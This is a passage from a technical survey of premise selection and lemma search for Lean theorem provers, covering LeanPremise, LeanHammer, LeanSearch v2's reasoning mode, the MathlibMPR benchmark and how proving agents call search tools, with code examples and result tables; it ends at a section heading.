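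ReProver learned to predict the premises in the next tactic, while LeanPremise learned to predict all the premises in the theorem's proof, including those the written proof doesn't name. For example, the one-line proof of a lemma about rational maps in algebraic geometry names two library facts and leaves the rest to the simplifier, `simp`. Zhu and colleagues extracted 12 premises from the compiled proof and the arguments to `simp`. They then removed basic facts of logic, such as the statement that p ↔ p is true, because a selector would otherwise recommend them constantly. Four premises remained, including a lemma that `simp` had found by itself.

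This procedure produced 469,965 proof states from 206,005 theorems, with an average of 12.45 relevant premises per state. The largest of the three trained models has 82 million parameters.

They also standardized the text the model reads. Lean prints every name in full and turns off notation, so `ℕ` becomes `Nat` and `∃` becomes `Exists`. The statement also includes variables declared earlier in the file. A lemma from a project with its own notation therefore reaches the model in the same format as a Mathlib lemma.

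### How LeanPremise includes a user's new lemmas

The server for LeanPremise stores vectors for one tagged version of Mathlib and Lean's core libraries. It computes vectors for anything else when the user asks for suggestions:

1. Lean collects the premises that are accessible at that point in the user's file.
2. It converts the ones that are new to the server into standardized text and sends them along with the proof state.
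3. The server computes a vector for the state and one for each new premise.
4. It ranks the accessible premises by cosine similarity and returns the best ones.

The user's own Lean session determines the candidates, so the results can include a lemma the user proved a minute ago without anyone rebuilding an index. They exclude lemmas that exist only in a newer version of Mathlib than the one the project pins.

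The number of new premises is limited, and the package's page on Reservoir gives 8,192 as an example limit. Above the limit, Lean prints a warning and sends only part of the list, keeping premises from the current file first and then those from the most recently imported modules. Mathlib lemmas newer than the server's version should also count toward the limit. At 5,000 new theorems a month, a project less than two months ahead of the server could reach a limit of 8,192.

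The first request in a file can take 10 to 20 seconds, because Lean has to convert all the new premises to text. The first request from a project after the server restarts can take two minutes. Later requests are much faster, since the server keeps recent vectors and reuses them for all users. Zhu and colleagues measured about one second per request in Mathlib on a server without a GPU. Anyone who doesn't want to send unpublished lemmas to a public service can run their own server.

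LeanPremise also works outside the hammer, through Lean's interface for library suggestions. According to Lean's documentation, a suggestion engine receives the goal, the maximum number of results and optionally the name of the calling tactic. It returns names with scores and can add a flag, for instance to use an equation from right to left. A tactic such as `grind` can then use LeanPremise's suggestions.

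### From a list of lemmas to a finished proof

LeanHammer is the hammer that Zhu and colleagues built around LeanPremise. It combines four existing programs:

- Aesop searches for a proof inside Lean by applying rules and splitting the goal into smaller goals.
- Lean-auto translates a goal and a set of lemmas from Lean's logic into higher-order logic, a simpler system that outside provers can handle.
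- Zipperposition, an automated theorem prover, looks for a proof of the translated goal.
- Duper, a weaker prover that works inside Lean, finds the proof again from only the lemmas that Zipperposition used. Lean can then check it.

Aesop first tries its own rules. If these don't quickly finish the goal, it can apply any of LeanPremise's first 32 lemmas directly, or send a goal to Zipperposition along with the first 16. It gives direct applications higher priority.

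Zhu and colleagues work through a theorem about a number system in which any two elements have a greatest common divisor. It states that y is associated with gcd(x, y), meaning equal to it up to an invertible factor, exactly when y divides x. LeanHammer found a proof equivalent to this one:

```lean
theorem associated_gcd_right_iff [GCDMonoid α] {x y : α} :
    Associated y (gcd x y) ↔ y ∣ x := by
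  apply Iff.intro
  · intro a
    duper [a, GCDMonoid.gcd_dvd_left, Associated.dvd_iff_dvd_left]
  · intro a
    apply associated_of_dvd_dvd
    · duper [a, GCDMonoid.dvd_gcd, Associated.dvd, Associated.refl]
    · apply GCDMonoid.gcd_dvd_right
```

Aesop split the equivalence into its two directions. For the forward direction, Zipperposition needed only two of its 16 lemmas, those ranked 1 and 6, and Duper rebuilt the proof from those two.

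The other direction requires `associated_of_dvd_dvd`, which states that two elements are associated if each divides the other. LeanPremise ranked this lemma 18th, so Zipperposition didn't receive it and couldn't prove the goal. A system that relied on the first few results would have failed here, but Aesop received 32 lemmas, including this one, and applied it. This left two goals. LeanHammer closed one with Duper and the other with the lemma ranked 4th.

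The user only has to write `hammer`. According to LeanHammer's documentation, if `hammer` succeeds, it suggests a script to replace the call. The finished proof names its lemmas, so it doesn't need the server again. If the server is unavailable, LeanHammer falls back on MePo, a relevance filter by Meng and Paulson that compares symbols and needs no trained model.

### What "21% more goals" means

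Zhu and colleagues report that LeanHammer solves 21% more goals with LeanPremise than with existing selectors. They tested it on 500 Mathlib theorems held out of the training data. LeanHammer had up to five minutes per theorem and up to ten seconds per call to Zipperposition.

They ran LeanHammer in four settings. The default uses the full pipeline, while the others leave out Zipperposition, Aesop, or Aesop's direct use of the selected lemmas. The last column below counts theorems proved in at least one of the four settings.

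| Source of the lemmas | Recall@32 | Proved, default setting | Proved, any setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 16.9% | 16.9% |
| ReProver, retrained | 38.7% | 12.0% | 22.3% |
| MePo | 42.1% | 26.3% | 27.5% |
| LeanPremise, largest model | 72.7% | 30.1% | 33.3% |
| The human proof | 100% | 41.0% | 43.0% |

The 21% is a relative gain, from 27.5% to 33.3%, which is 5.8 percentage points or about 29 theorems. Running `hammer` once uses the default setting, where the gain over MePo is 14%, or about 19 theorems. MePo had a small advantage in this comparison because Zhu and colleagues tuned its parameters on the test data.

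In the default setting, LeanHammer proved 35.9% of the theorems with at least one of the two selectors, so about 48 theorems were proved only with LeanPremise and about 29 only with MePo. MePo is therefore useful even when the server is working. The package can alternate between the two rankings, but this differs from running LeanHammer once with each selector, because each contributes only half of the combined list.

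ReProver's result in the default setting is worse than the result with no lemmas supplied, probably because Aesop treats each suggestion as a possible step, so irrelevant ones use up its time. Zhu and colleagues also found that supplying too many of LeanPremise's suggestions lowered the success rate.

Better premise selection has a limited effect on LeanHammer. LeanPremise found 73% more of the needed premises than MePo, but even a perfect selector would leave more than half of the theorems unproved. To find out why, Zhu and colleagues supplied the premises from the human proof and ran the setting that relies on Zipperposition alone. Lean-auto could not translate 21.7% of the problems, and Zipperposition failed to prove another 43.6%. Some of these needed induction or arithmetic, which Zipperposition handles poorly. Almost all the theorems that LeanHammer proved have human proofs of one or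 two lines, so it is mainly useful for filling small gaps in a longer proof.

LeanPremise kept most of its benefit outside Mathlib, where the server has to embed a project's own lemmas. On theorems from six other Lean projects, LeanHammer proved 20.7% with LeanPremise, 14.9% with no lemmas and 26.1% with the lemmas from the human proofs. LeanPremise raised the rate from 6% to 24% in the Seymour project but left it at 38% in Foundation. An error that Zhu and colleagues consider fixable reduced the rate for the Carleson project to zero.

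### Planning the whole proof first

None of these selectors plans the proof. In the cyclotomic exercise, somebody has to think of cyclotomic polynomials before a search can find the lemmas about them.

In LeanSearch v2's reasoning mode, a language model does this. Gao and colleagues start from the theorem's formal statement and a description in ordinary language, and the process then runs in a loop:

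1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes a sketch of the proof. Each step describes a mathematical move and includes a query for the result it needs. The model doesn't write Lean code or name Mathlib lemmas.
2. The standard mode of LeanSearch v2 answers each query with a ranked list.
3. Another language model, Kimi K2 Instruct, acts as a filter and labels each candidate as relevant to its step or not. It can reject the whole list.
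4. Sonnet 4.5 acts as a judge and decides whether the remaining lemmas support the sketch as a whole. If they don't, it explains which steps failed and why, and Sonnet 4.5 writes a new sketch from that feedback. The process then continues from step 2.

The loop allows at most three revisions. Gao and colleagues run two copies in parallel for each theorem.

For the cyclotomic exercise, a sketch could include the step "the quotient is the p-th cyclotomic polynomial". Sonnet 4.5 can write this step using ordinary algebra, without any information about Mathlib. The resulting query contains the word "cyclotomic", which the search engine can match.

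The filter's ability to reject a whole list matters. If the reasoning mode always kept the first five results, the judge would receive five lemmas for every step and might overlook a step that had no support. An empty list shows the judge that the search found nothing useful, and the feedback can then include a request for a different route.

This division of labor works well for recently added lemmas when the mathematics is familiar, because the sketch needs no lemma names and a new lemma only has to be in the index. It works less well for lemmas about concepts defined after the language model's training cutoff, because the model can't include such a concept in a sketch unless the theorem's statement mentions it.

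### Combining the lists

At the end of the loop, each step has its own list of lemmas, and the same lemma can appear in several. LeanSearch v2 combines the lists by rank. If lemma d is at position i in list j, counting from 0, its score is

```
score(d) = Σⱼ 1 / log₂(iⱼ(d) + 2)
```

where the sum covers only the lists that contain d. The weights are the same as in nDCG: 1 for first place, 0.63 for second and 0.5 for third. A lemma that ranks first in one list and third in another scores 1.5, and a lemma that ranks second in two lists scores 1.26. Both end up ahead of a lemma that ranks first in a single list.

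Gao and colleagues originally ranked each lemma by its highest similarity or reranker score in any list. This worked badly near the top of the combined ranking because scores for different queries aren't on the same scale, a problem that using ranks avoids. For example, the best match for one query may score 0.9, while an equally good match for another may score 0.6.

The rule favors lemmas that suit several steps. If only one step needs a lemma and the lemma ranks third for that step, it falls behind the top two results for every other step. In the cyclotomic exercise, each of the three lemmas serves a different purpose, so each would have to rank near the top of the list for its own step.

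### A benchmark made from merged pull requests

To test retrieval for whole proofs, Gao and colleagues built MathlibMPR from 69 theorems in merged pull requests, which are changes to Mathlib that its maintainers have reviewed and accepted. Experts picked theorems whose proofs involve real mathematical work and left out trivial restatements and special cases. All the pull requests are newer than the indexes of the search engines being compared, so no engine could return the theorem itself.

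For each theorem, the experts identified the key steps of the merged proof and the Mathlib declarations behind them. They sorted the declarations into premise groups. Each group contains different formal versions of the same fact, and finding any one of them counts. A theorem has one to eight groups, with an average of 2.96. For some theorems, the experts also worked out a different proof that Mathlib supports and listed its groups as an alternative.

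One of the theorems, from probability, concerns a random outcome in a space Y that depends on an input x. Under mild conditions on Y, a single measurable function f can produce the outcome as f(x, u), where u is a uniformly random number between 0 and 1. The proof first reduces the problem to the case where Y is the interval from 0 to 1. The lemmas about inverting a distribution function apply only after this reduction. Gao and colleagues note that nothing in the theorem's statement suggests the reduction.

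Another theorem, from category theory, has an elegant proof that uses sheaves, but that proof would need much more theory than Mathlib has. The merged proof uses an elementary, less elegant argument instead. A model that knows the mathematics may well sketch the sheaf proof first. The judge's feedback is meant to catch sketches like this, which rely on theory missing from Mathlib.

### How much of a proof each system found

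Gao and colleagues compared the reasoning mode with the premise selectors described above and with DIVER, INF-X-Retriever and ReasonIR, which are general search systems for questions that require reasoning. Group recall is the share of a theorem's premise groups that a system found, averaged over the theorems. A theorem counts as fully covered if the results include a lemma from every group of at least one complete route.

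| System | Group recall, first 10 | Group recall, first 50 | Fully covered, first 10 | Fully covered, first 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeanSearch v2, reasoning mode | 46.1% | 57.1% | 30.4% | 43.5% |
| DIVER | 38.0% | 55.0% | 24.6% | 37.7% |
| INF-X-Retriever | 28.2% | 42.6% | 18.8% | 24.6% |
| ReasonIR | 26.9% | 43.8% | 18.8% | 30.4% |
| LeanStateSearch | 9.3% | 20.0% | 2.9% | 13.0% |
| ReProver | 5.5% | 10.3% | 1.4% | 4.3% |
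| LeanPremise | 4.8% | 11.5% | 1.4% | 5.8% |

In the first ten results, the reasoning mode fully covered 21 theorems and DIVER covered 17. A difference of four theorems is too few to rank the two with much confidence, though the reasoning mode also led at the other list lengths that Gao and colleagues tested. Their allowance for alternative routes hardly affects the result, since counting only the merged proof lowers the reasoning mode's total by one theorem.

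DIVER nearly catches up with the reasoning mode on group recall in the first 50 results. The reasoning mode returns only about 31 lemmas per theorem on average, because the filter removes the rest, while DIVER always returns 100. The main benefit of planning is therefore a shorter list with more of the right lemmas near the top, which is useful for a prover that can process only a few results.

DIVER is also the closest to the reasoning mode in method. One language model expands the query before the search, and another reranks the results. But the expansion contributed little, since DIVER scored 38.5% without it. INF-X-Retriever's optional query rewriter lowered group recall in the first ten results from 28.2% to 17.4%. Its developers trained it to condense long questions, but these queries were already concise.

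Even the best system failed to return a complete set of lemmas in its first ten results for more than two thirds of the theorems. A prover may still be able to prove these theorems by searching again or proving the missing fact itself.

### Why 9.3% is a poor verdict on premise selectors

The gap between 46.1% and 9.3% is far too large to be chance, but it mostly reflects how Gao and colleagues set up the comparison. They acknowledge part of this, attributing the low scores to the selectors having been made for a different purpose.

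Each premise selector received one query per theorem, the proof state before the first tactic. In normal use, a prover would query the selector again after every step, as ReProver does. In the gcd example, a single query at the start would probably miss `mod_self`, but ReProver could find it two tactics later. Nobody has yet run the selectors on the successive states of these 69 proofs and combined the results, which would be a fairer test of how many of a proof's lemmas they can find.

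The reasoning mode and the general search systems also had more information, because their queries included a plain-language description of the theorem. Such a description can contain standard terms that the formal statement lacks. The selectors received only formal text, because they were trained on that input.

The systems also searched different collections of premises. The general search systems used the informalized Mathlib index that Gao and colleagues built for LeanSearch v2. ReProver searched the premises from the LeanDojo benchmark, LeanPremise searched the collection released with its model, and LeanStateSearch searched the database on its own server. Some of these collections may have lacked needed lemmas. Gao and colleagues limited the main comparison on MathlibQR to shared declarations, but they describe no such step for MathlibMPR. LeanPremise also searched a fixed collection,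 without embedding anything new in the user's project.

LeanPremise and MathlibMPR also differ in which premises count as correct. LeanPremise was trained to find every premise that a proof uses, including minor facts that the simplifier needs. The experts who made MathlibMPR listed only the lemmas behind the key steps, so LeanPremise would get no credit there for correctly predicting minor premises.

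The low scores do support the narrower conclusion that a prover can't rely on a premise selector to provide a plan from the initial proof state of a research-level theorem. A prover without a plan will probably do better if it writes a sketch first and then uses the selector on the sketch's smaller goals.

### When the judge accepts no sketch

For 23 of the 69 theorems, the judge rejected every sketch from both parallel runs, including revisions. It accepted the first sketch for 29 theorems, a sketch revised once for 11 and a sketch revised twice for 6. The judge never accepted a third revision, so allowing a fourth would probably change little.

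The two runs both finished in 49 cases and had the same outcome in 47 of them. When the judge rejects everything, the cause is therefore more likely to be the theorem, or a weakness both runs share, than an unlucky first sketch.

The judge accepted sketches for 46 theorems, but the first 50 results contained every lemma of a route the experts had listed for only 30. So for at least 16 theorems, the judge accepted a set of lemmas that didn't complete any listed route. Some of these sketches may follow valid routes that the experts didn't think of. In other cases the judge may have been wrong, since it is a language model that reads descriptions and doesn't try to build the proof in Lean.

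When no sketch passes, LeanSearch v2 combines the latest filtered lists from both runs and returns them. This is reasonable because a failed plan can still turn up useful lemmas. But the ranked list alone doesn't show whether the judge approved the plan behind it, and in a third of these cases the judge had not.

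## How a prover uses search while it writes a proof

A search only returns candidate lemmas, so the prover still has to choose one, fit it to the goal and get Lean to accept it. An agent states the fact it lacks, searches, reads the results, tries one in Lean, and uses the compiler's response to decide whether to search again.

### One search from start to finish

*Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (Chung, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes the record of a prover's search on a problem from the 1959 International Mathematical Olympiad. The problem asks for a proof that the fraction (21n + 4)/(14n + 3) is in lowest terms for every natural number n. In Lean, the goal is to prove that the greatest common divisor of the numerator and denominator is 1.

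On paper, this follows from 3(14n + 3) − 2(21n + 4) = 1, because any common divisor of the two numbers must also divide 1. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so the model moved the subtracted term to the other side to get (14n + 3) · 3 = (21n + 4) · 2 + 1. The proof still needs the fact that an equation of this form implies the greatest common divisor is 1.

The model had only one search tool, a version of LeanSearch. A semantic engine is also the right choice here, because the model knew what the lemma should state but not its name. A Loogle query for `Nat.gcd` alone would return far too many results. The model's query repeated the exercise, including its numbers, and mentioned linear combinations. A general query such as "x · a = y · b + 1 implies gcd 1" would have been closer to the lemma, but the search worked anyway. These were the first two results:

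| Lemma | Hypothesis | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| `Tactic.NormNum.nat_gcd_helper_2'` | x · a = y · b + 1 | gcd(x, y) = 1 |
| `Tactic.NormNum.nat_gcd_helper_1'` | y · b = x · a + 1 | gcd(x, y) = 1 |

Both signatures list x, y, a and b in round brackets, which means that the prover has to supply all four numbers in that order. In the recorded run, the model compared the hypotheses and chose the second lemma. A prover that took the first result and matched it to the equation would write this:

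```lean
example (n : ℕ) : Nat.gcd (21*n + 4) (14*n + 3) = 1 := by
  exact Tactic.NormNum.nat_gcd_helper_2' (14*n + 3) (21*n + 4) 3 2 (by ring)
```

Lean rejects this with a type mismatch. The equation fits the lemma's hypothesis if x is 14n + 3, but then the conclusion is about gcd(14n + 3, 21n + 4), and the goal has the two numbers in the opposite order. The prover can swap them first with `rw [Nat.gcd_comm]` or use the other lemma:

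```lean
  exact Tactic.NormNum.nat_gcd_helper_1' _ _ 2 3 (by ring)
```

The underscores let Lean fill in x and y from the goal. The prover doesn't need a new search, because the right lemma was already in the results.

### Checking the name and the statement

Before using a search result, the prover should check it against the project's pinned version of Mathlib. The command `#check` followed by the name prints the statement, or an error if the name doesn't exist. The prover should also read the statement, because a name from a newer index can refer to a different lemma in an older project, as happens with `add_le_add_left` and `add_le_add_right`, whose names were swapped.

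The prover also has to compare how general the lemma and the goal are. In another of Chung and colleagues' records, the goal was to prove that the product of the nonzero elements of a finite field is −1. The search returned `FiniteField.prod_univ_units_id_eq_neg_one`. This lemma assumes only a commutative ring without zero divisors that has finitely many invertible elements. A finite field meets these conditions, and Lean checks this automatically.

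The same lemma doesn't apply if the goal is more general. For example, a prover might need the product of the invertible elements of the integers modulo 8. The lemma's description would seem to match, but this ring has zero divisors (2 · 4 = 0), so Lean gives an error because it can't find the required instance. Searching for a more general lemma wouldn't help, because the product isn't −1 in this ring. The invertible elements are 1, 3, 5 and 7, and their product is 105, which is 1 modulo 8.

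Lean's response therefore helps the prover decide what to do next:

| Lean's response | Common cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown identifier | The name is wrong or comes from another version | Search the project's own copy of Mathlib |
| Type mismatch | The arguments are in the wrong order, or the conclusion differs | Reread the signature and look for a twin lemma |
| Missing instance | The lemma assumes more structure than the goal has | Check that the claim is true, then look for weaker assumptions |
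| New goals remain | The lemma applies, but its hypotheses still need proof | Prove them, or search for each one |

### How the tools reach the model

People have long done this by hand. *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows* (Collins, Frieder and colleagues, 2026), a small user study, quotes a participant who used LeanSearch in the browser and was gradually moving to the `#search` command inside the Lean editor. Another participant used it to find theorems that probably already existed, and missed it more than any other tool when the study's rules forbade tools.

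A language model needs a text interface, and the simplest is a function call. The prompt describes each tool's name, purpose and arguments. The model then writes a short structured request, such as this one from the finite field example:

```json
{"name": "leansearch", "arguments": {"query": "product of nonzero elements of finite field"}}
```

The harness, which is the program that runs the model, carries out the request and adds the results to the model's context.

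Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets one tool server work with different agents. A widely used server for Lean is Dressler's lean-lsp-mcp. It connects the agent to Lean's language server, the program that shows goals and errors in a person's editor. Its tools cover the whole cycle:

| Step | Tool |
|---|---|
| See what remains to prove | `lean_goal` |
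| Find a name in the project and its libraries | `lean_local_search` |
| Search Mathlib by shape or by meaning | `lean_loogle`, `lean_leansearch` |
| Read a declaration's full statement | `lean_hover_info` |
| Try several tactics at the same point | `lean_multi_attempt` |
| Read the compiler's errors | `lean_diagnostic_messages` |

Developers can also run a search engine on their own machines. *WybeCoder* (Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues, 2026) ran Loogle and LeanExplore locally for an agent that writes programs and Lean proofs that the programs are correct. Chung and colleagues built their own index and used it on about 250,000 problems. At Lean Finder's public rate limit, one search per problem would have taken nearly six days.

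### When to search

A prover can write the proof from memory and search only after Lean reports an error. This avoids searches for lemmas it remembers correctly. An error can reveal a bad citation, but if the prover doesn't know that a lemma exists, it never cites it, so no error triggers a search. It then proves the fact in a longer way or gets stuck on something else. This method therefore works poorly for lemmas added after the training cutoff.

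Chung and colleagues instead prompted the model to write a proof plan first, using LeanSearch to find relevant theorems, and then write the Lean code. This suits a prover that, like theirs, writes its proof once and never sees the compiler's output. But the model may search for facts it already knows, and it can't yet search for the small facts that only become relevant partway through a proof.

A compromise is to write the theorem's statement before searching. *AIPROVER* (Jana, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that translates theorems and proofs from ordinary mathematical language into Lean. Its instructions are to write the statement with `sorry` as the proof within its first few actions, compile it, and only then look for lemmas. Jana, Hoang and colleagues explain that agents that search first tend to run out of budget before writing anything.

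A later version of the harness enforces this rule. If the agent has used up its initial allowance of searches and its answer file still contains no theorem, the search tools stop working until it writes one. Jana and colleagues had Claude Code rewrite the harness repeatedly and kept the version that scored best. With the new harness, the agent, running on the same model, both correctly stated and proved 22.6% of the theorems, up from 15.7%. The harness changed in several other ways too, so the effect of the search rule alone is unknown.

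WybeCoder has separate loops for compiling and searching. In the outer loop, the agent writes Lean code and reads the errors. When it needs a lemma, it enters an inner loop, where it can search several times before it exits or reaches a limit. It then summarizes what it found, and the harness deletes the search messages from its history. Gloeckle and colleagues wanted this design to save context and refocus the model on the proof. Adding search didn't raise WybeCoder's success rate.

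Such a summary has to be precise. If it records that a suitable lemma about greatest common divisors exists but not the order of its arguments, the agent will have to look the lemma up again. Listing the candidates that failed also helps, because otherwise the agent may find and try them again.

### Training a specialized prover to search

A general coding agent can use a new tool from its description alone, but a specialized prover may have lost this ability. Goedel-Prover-V2 is a version of Qwen3-32B, a general model with 32 billion parameters, trained further on about 1.8 million examples of formal mathematics. Chung and colleagues tested both models on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which covers ordinary tools such as weather services and databases. On the main part, Qwen3 made the right calls in 89.4% of cases and Goedel-Prover in under 5%.

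To restore the skill, they needed examples that combined sensible searches with correct Lean proofs, which neither model could produce alone. They therefore divided the work:

1. Qwen3 worked on about 250,000 problems in Lean and searched with LeanSearch when it seemed useful.
2. Chung and colleagues kept its searches but threw away its proofs, of which fewer than 1 in 200 compiled.
3. Goedel-Prover read the searches and their results and wrote a new proof. About 21% of these compiled.
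4. The final data included only examples whose proof compiled and used at least one theorem from the search results.

This left 18,000 examples. Chung and colleagues trained on all of them, and also on selections of 1,000 and 100 that favored varied queries and proofs with several retrieved theorems. They started from two versions of Goedel-Prover, taken before and after its final stage of reinforcement learning.

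The table shows how many problems each model solved in at least one of 32 attempts. ProofNet has 186 problems from undergraduate mathematics, and miniF2F has 244 at competition level.

| Starting version | Search examples | ProofNet | miniF2F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | None | 40 | 205 |
| | 100 | 48 | 200 |
| | 1,000 | 52 | 202 |
| | 18,000 | 52 | 208 |
| After reinforcement learning | None | 42 | 214 |
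| | 100 | 50 | 203 |
| | 1,000 | 50 | 206 |
| | 18,000 | 50 | 205 |

Training on one hundred examples was enough for most of the gain on ProofNet. It also raised the function-calling test score to 83.8%, although every example was about Lean. The model had evidently kept the ability to use tools, and the training only had to reactivate it.

On miniF2F, the stronger starting version lost 8 to 11 problems, about as many as it gained on ProofNet, though Chung and colleagues describe the changes on miniF2F as mild. Competition problems usually depend more on clever algebra than on library lemmas, so searching probably helps less. The retrained models still searched in more than 99% of their attempts. All their training examples included a search, so none covered a case where searching was unnecessary. The function-calling test also includes requests that none of the available tools fit. Qwen3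 correctly made no call in 80% of these cases, but the model trained on 100 examples did so in only 22%.

The study also gives some evidence that search supplied lemmas the model didn't know. Chung and colleagues listed every theorem name that the original model had written in any attempt at ProofNet. After the model was trained on 100 examples, 45% of the uses of retrieved theorems in its successful proofs were of theorems whose names were not on this list. These included Wilson's theorem for finite fields and the fact that a quotient of a solvable group is solvable. Of the 48 problems solved, 36 had a proof that used at least one such theorem.

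The 36 problems may not all have depended on search. The original model solved 40 problems without it, so it could probably already prove many of the 36 another way. Chung and colleagues don't report how the retrained models perform with search turned off, which would separate the benefit of the lemmas from that of the extra training.

### What current agents are told, and whether they need it

In *Numina-Lean-Agent*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) connect Claude Code to lean-lsp-mcp, the semantic search engine LeanDex and two tools that consult other language models, and let it decide when to search and which tool to call. With Claude Opus 4.5, this agent solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition. The researchers write that local search and Loogle together ensure that every theorem the model cites exists, but the agent still has to run those searches.

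AIProver's instructions are more explicit about this risk. They warn that some search tools index a different version of Mathlib, and tell the agent to confirm unfamiliar names with `lean_local_search` or `lean_hover_info`. This matters because Jana and colleagues' project uses Lean 4.23.0, which was about a year old when they published in October 2026. The instructions also list invented lemma names as one of three mistakes behind most failures.

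Special instructions may matter less as models improve. Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor write in *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* (20 November 2026) that in February and March they had to set up their own workflows, skills (instruction files for an agent) and MCP tools to formalize their papers, but that this is "now largely unnecessary". Their basic prompts are for papers under 150 pages that rely only on Mathlib. The guide is for checking theorems, not for contributing to Mathlib, so missing an existing lemma matters less.

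Other developers still build Lean tools into their agents. *Lea* (2026), also from November, presents an agent for mathematicians that comes with Lean tools already connected. *Paper2Lean* (2026) describes several recent systems that combine retrieval with repeated repair, including Archon, which turns research-level arguments into Lean projects with many files.

Jana and colleagues' results help to explain the disagreement. They tested agents on 771 theorems with no public Lean version, allowing four attempts each. Claude Code with Opus 5 stated and proved 41.9% of the theorems correctly on its own, 72.5% with Numina-Lean-Agent's setup and 79.8% with AIProver's. The special setups clearly helped, but probably not by finding more lemmas. Without one, the share of theorems Claude Code stated correctly was also 41.9%, so it proved almost every theorem it stated correctly. The main difficulty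 was writing the right statement, which Liehr and colleagues expect a person to check.

### What a search costs

Every search uses turns. An agent that searches, reads the full statement and tries the lemma uses three turns on one candidate. `lean_multi_attempt` saves some turns by testing several candidates at once. Jana and colleagues' original harness allowed 60 turns, and 35 of 300 runs reached this limit with a correct statement but an unfinished proof. The later version allows 90 turns and warns the agent when it has used 55% and 80% of them. After a little over an hour, the harness blocks further searches but still lets the agent edit and compile.

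The results also fill the model's context, and most of them are close to what it needs but not quite right. If each search returned ten theorems, with 100 tokens for each theorem's formal and informal statements, sixteen searches would fill almost all of the 16,384 tokens that Chung and colleagues allowed for a training example. Current agents have much longer contexts, but Liu, Zhou and colleagues observed that a very long context made their agent noticeably worse at following instructions and focusing on a single goal. On the hardest Putnam problem, the agent kept getting stuck on one lemma until they gave that lemma to a separate agent with a fresh context.

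Developers can also give the searching to a separate agent. In *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory*, Lu, Tjoa and Cirac (2026) had one agent search Mathlib and another write the proof. The proof-writing agent then doesn't have to read all the rejected candidates, but it depends on the search agent to report exact lemma names and hypotheses.

A search result can also match the words of the query but not the mathematics. If the result is a lemma, this usually does little harm, because Lean rejects it. A wrong definition is more dangerous, because the file can compile with a valid proof of a different theorem. This may happen when an agent translating a theorem searches for Mathlib's version of a concept and chooses one with a similar name. Of 509 training runs with AIProver, 173 ended with a complete proof of the wrong statement and 205 with a correct result. One of the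 most common reasons for the wrong statements was that the agent had either chosen a similar-looking concept or written out the text's informal explanation instead of using Mathlib's definition. AIProver therefore instructs the agent to read what a definition means before using it, and to write the property out in full if it can't confirm a match.

### When Mathlib doesn't have the fact

A failed search doesn't prove that a lemma is missing, so the agent can reword the query, search for a more general version of the fact, and run `exact?` on the goal in its own project. It can also search for the definition of the main concept. If Mathlib doesn't define the concept, it can't have lemmas about it, so the agent can stop looking.

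The agent should also check that the fact is true as stated. In *MathlibLemma*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) asked experts to prove 138 statements that language models had written but failed to prove. The experts proved 107, and the most common problem with the other 31 was a missing hypothesis, such as that a function is integrable or a set is nonempty. An agent that leaves out such a condition may be searching for a lemma that can't exist.

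Liu, Xie and colleagues study what they call folklore lemmas, small facts that mathematicians use without comment but that Mathlib may lack. When such a lemma is missing, a prover has to derive it in the middle of another proof, which uses up context.

To find missing lemmas in advance, they gave GPT-5.1 the contents of 109 Mathlib files and asked it to suggest what was absent, which produced 9,148 statements. GPT-5.1 then removed those that looked false, and a third step repaired the Lean code of the rest. After they excluded statements that a standard tactic proved immediately, 4,028 remained. Seven model configurations tried to prove these without any search tool, with one attempt and up to two repairs. The best configuration proved 19%, and all seven together proved 37%, or 1,506 statements. The paid model calls for these proofs cost about $500, or 33 cents per successful proof.

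If a few good searches don't find a small fact, it can make sense to try proving it instead. The prover can state the fact as a separate lemma with `sorry` in place of the proof, finish the main argument, and prove the lemma later. If the lemma is harder than expected, the prover still has its work on the main argument.

It is harder to be sure that a lemma is missing. Liu, Xie and colleagues checked for duplicates mainly by comparing the wording of statements and running simple automation, and they acknowledge that some of their lemmas may restate facts already in Mathlib. They chose six, cleaned them up by hand and submitted them to Mathlib. Reviewers accepted three, including the fact that random variables that are equal almost everywhere have the same central moments. They rejected one because Mathlib already covered it, and the researchers did not pursue the other two further during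 the period the paper covers.

When Mathlib lacks a whole theory, the agent has to either build it or find a proof that avoids it. Lu, Tjoa and Cirac's agents did both while formalizing a theorem from quantum physics about when two sets of matrices describe the same states. For a special case, they found an unusual proof through the Skolem–Noether theorem, because Mathlib already had the ring theory it needed. The general case required results about quantum operations that Mathlib didn't have, so the agents wrote them. The core of the project was about 62,000 lines of Lean and cost an estimated $5,548.

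## Which benchmarks test lemmas the model has not seen

A benchmark can test a model on theorems it has never seen, or on theorems whose proofs require lemmas it has never seen. Only the second kind can show whether retrieval makes up for lemmas missing from the model's training data.

An Olympiad problem from this summer is a new theorem, but its proof probably uses facts about primes and inequalities that have been in Mathlib for years. A model trained in 2024 may have memorized the names of all these lemmas. But an old textbook exercise tests an unseen lemma if its only short Lean proof uses a result added to Mathlib last month.

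Most benchmarks with unseen material put it in the prompt, so they test whether the model can use a lemma it is given. A benchmark also tests search if the prover has to find the lemma in a library.

### Why competition problems say little about search

The most widely used Lean benchmarks pose new theorems that need only old lemmas. miniF2F has 488 competition problems, half of them for testing, and PutnamBench draws on the undergraduate Putnam competition. Each problem is a single statement that relies on Mathlib alone. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *VeriSoftBench* that 662 PutnamBench theorems depend on an average of 3.3 library items and on nothing from a surrounding project. PutnamBench has no reference proofs to show which lemmas a solution needs, so nobody can check whether a search found them.

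Hu, Zhu and Welleck (2024), in *miniCTX*, provide direct evidence that miniF2F does not measure a prover's ability to use new material. They trained two provers from the same base model. One received only the current proof state, and the other also received the preceding part of the file. On miniF2F, the two provers scored 32.8% and 33.6%. On the miniCTX benchmark, whose theorems come from real projects, they scored 19.5% and 35.9%. A miniF2F file contains almost nothing before the theorem, so the second prover has little extra material to use.

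Strong provers also leave little room for improvement on these sets. *SorryDB* (Letson, Sarra and colleagues, 2026) cites a 99.4% result on PutnamBench from the company Logical Intelligence, so even a perfect search engine could add at most 0.6 percentage points. Newer sets such as FATE-H, in algebra, and LeanCat, in category theory, are harder, but they too pose new theorems over an existing library.

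### How an old version penalizes newer names

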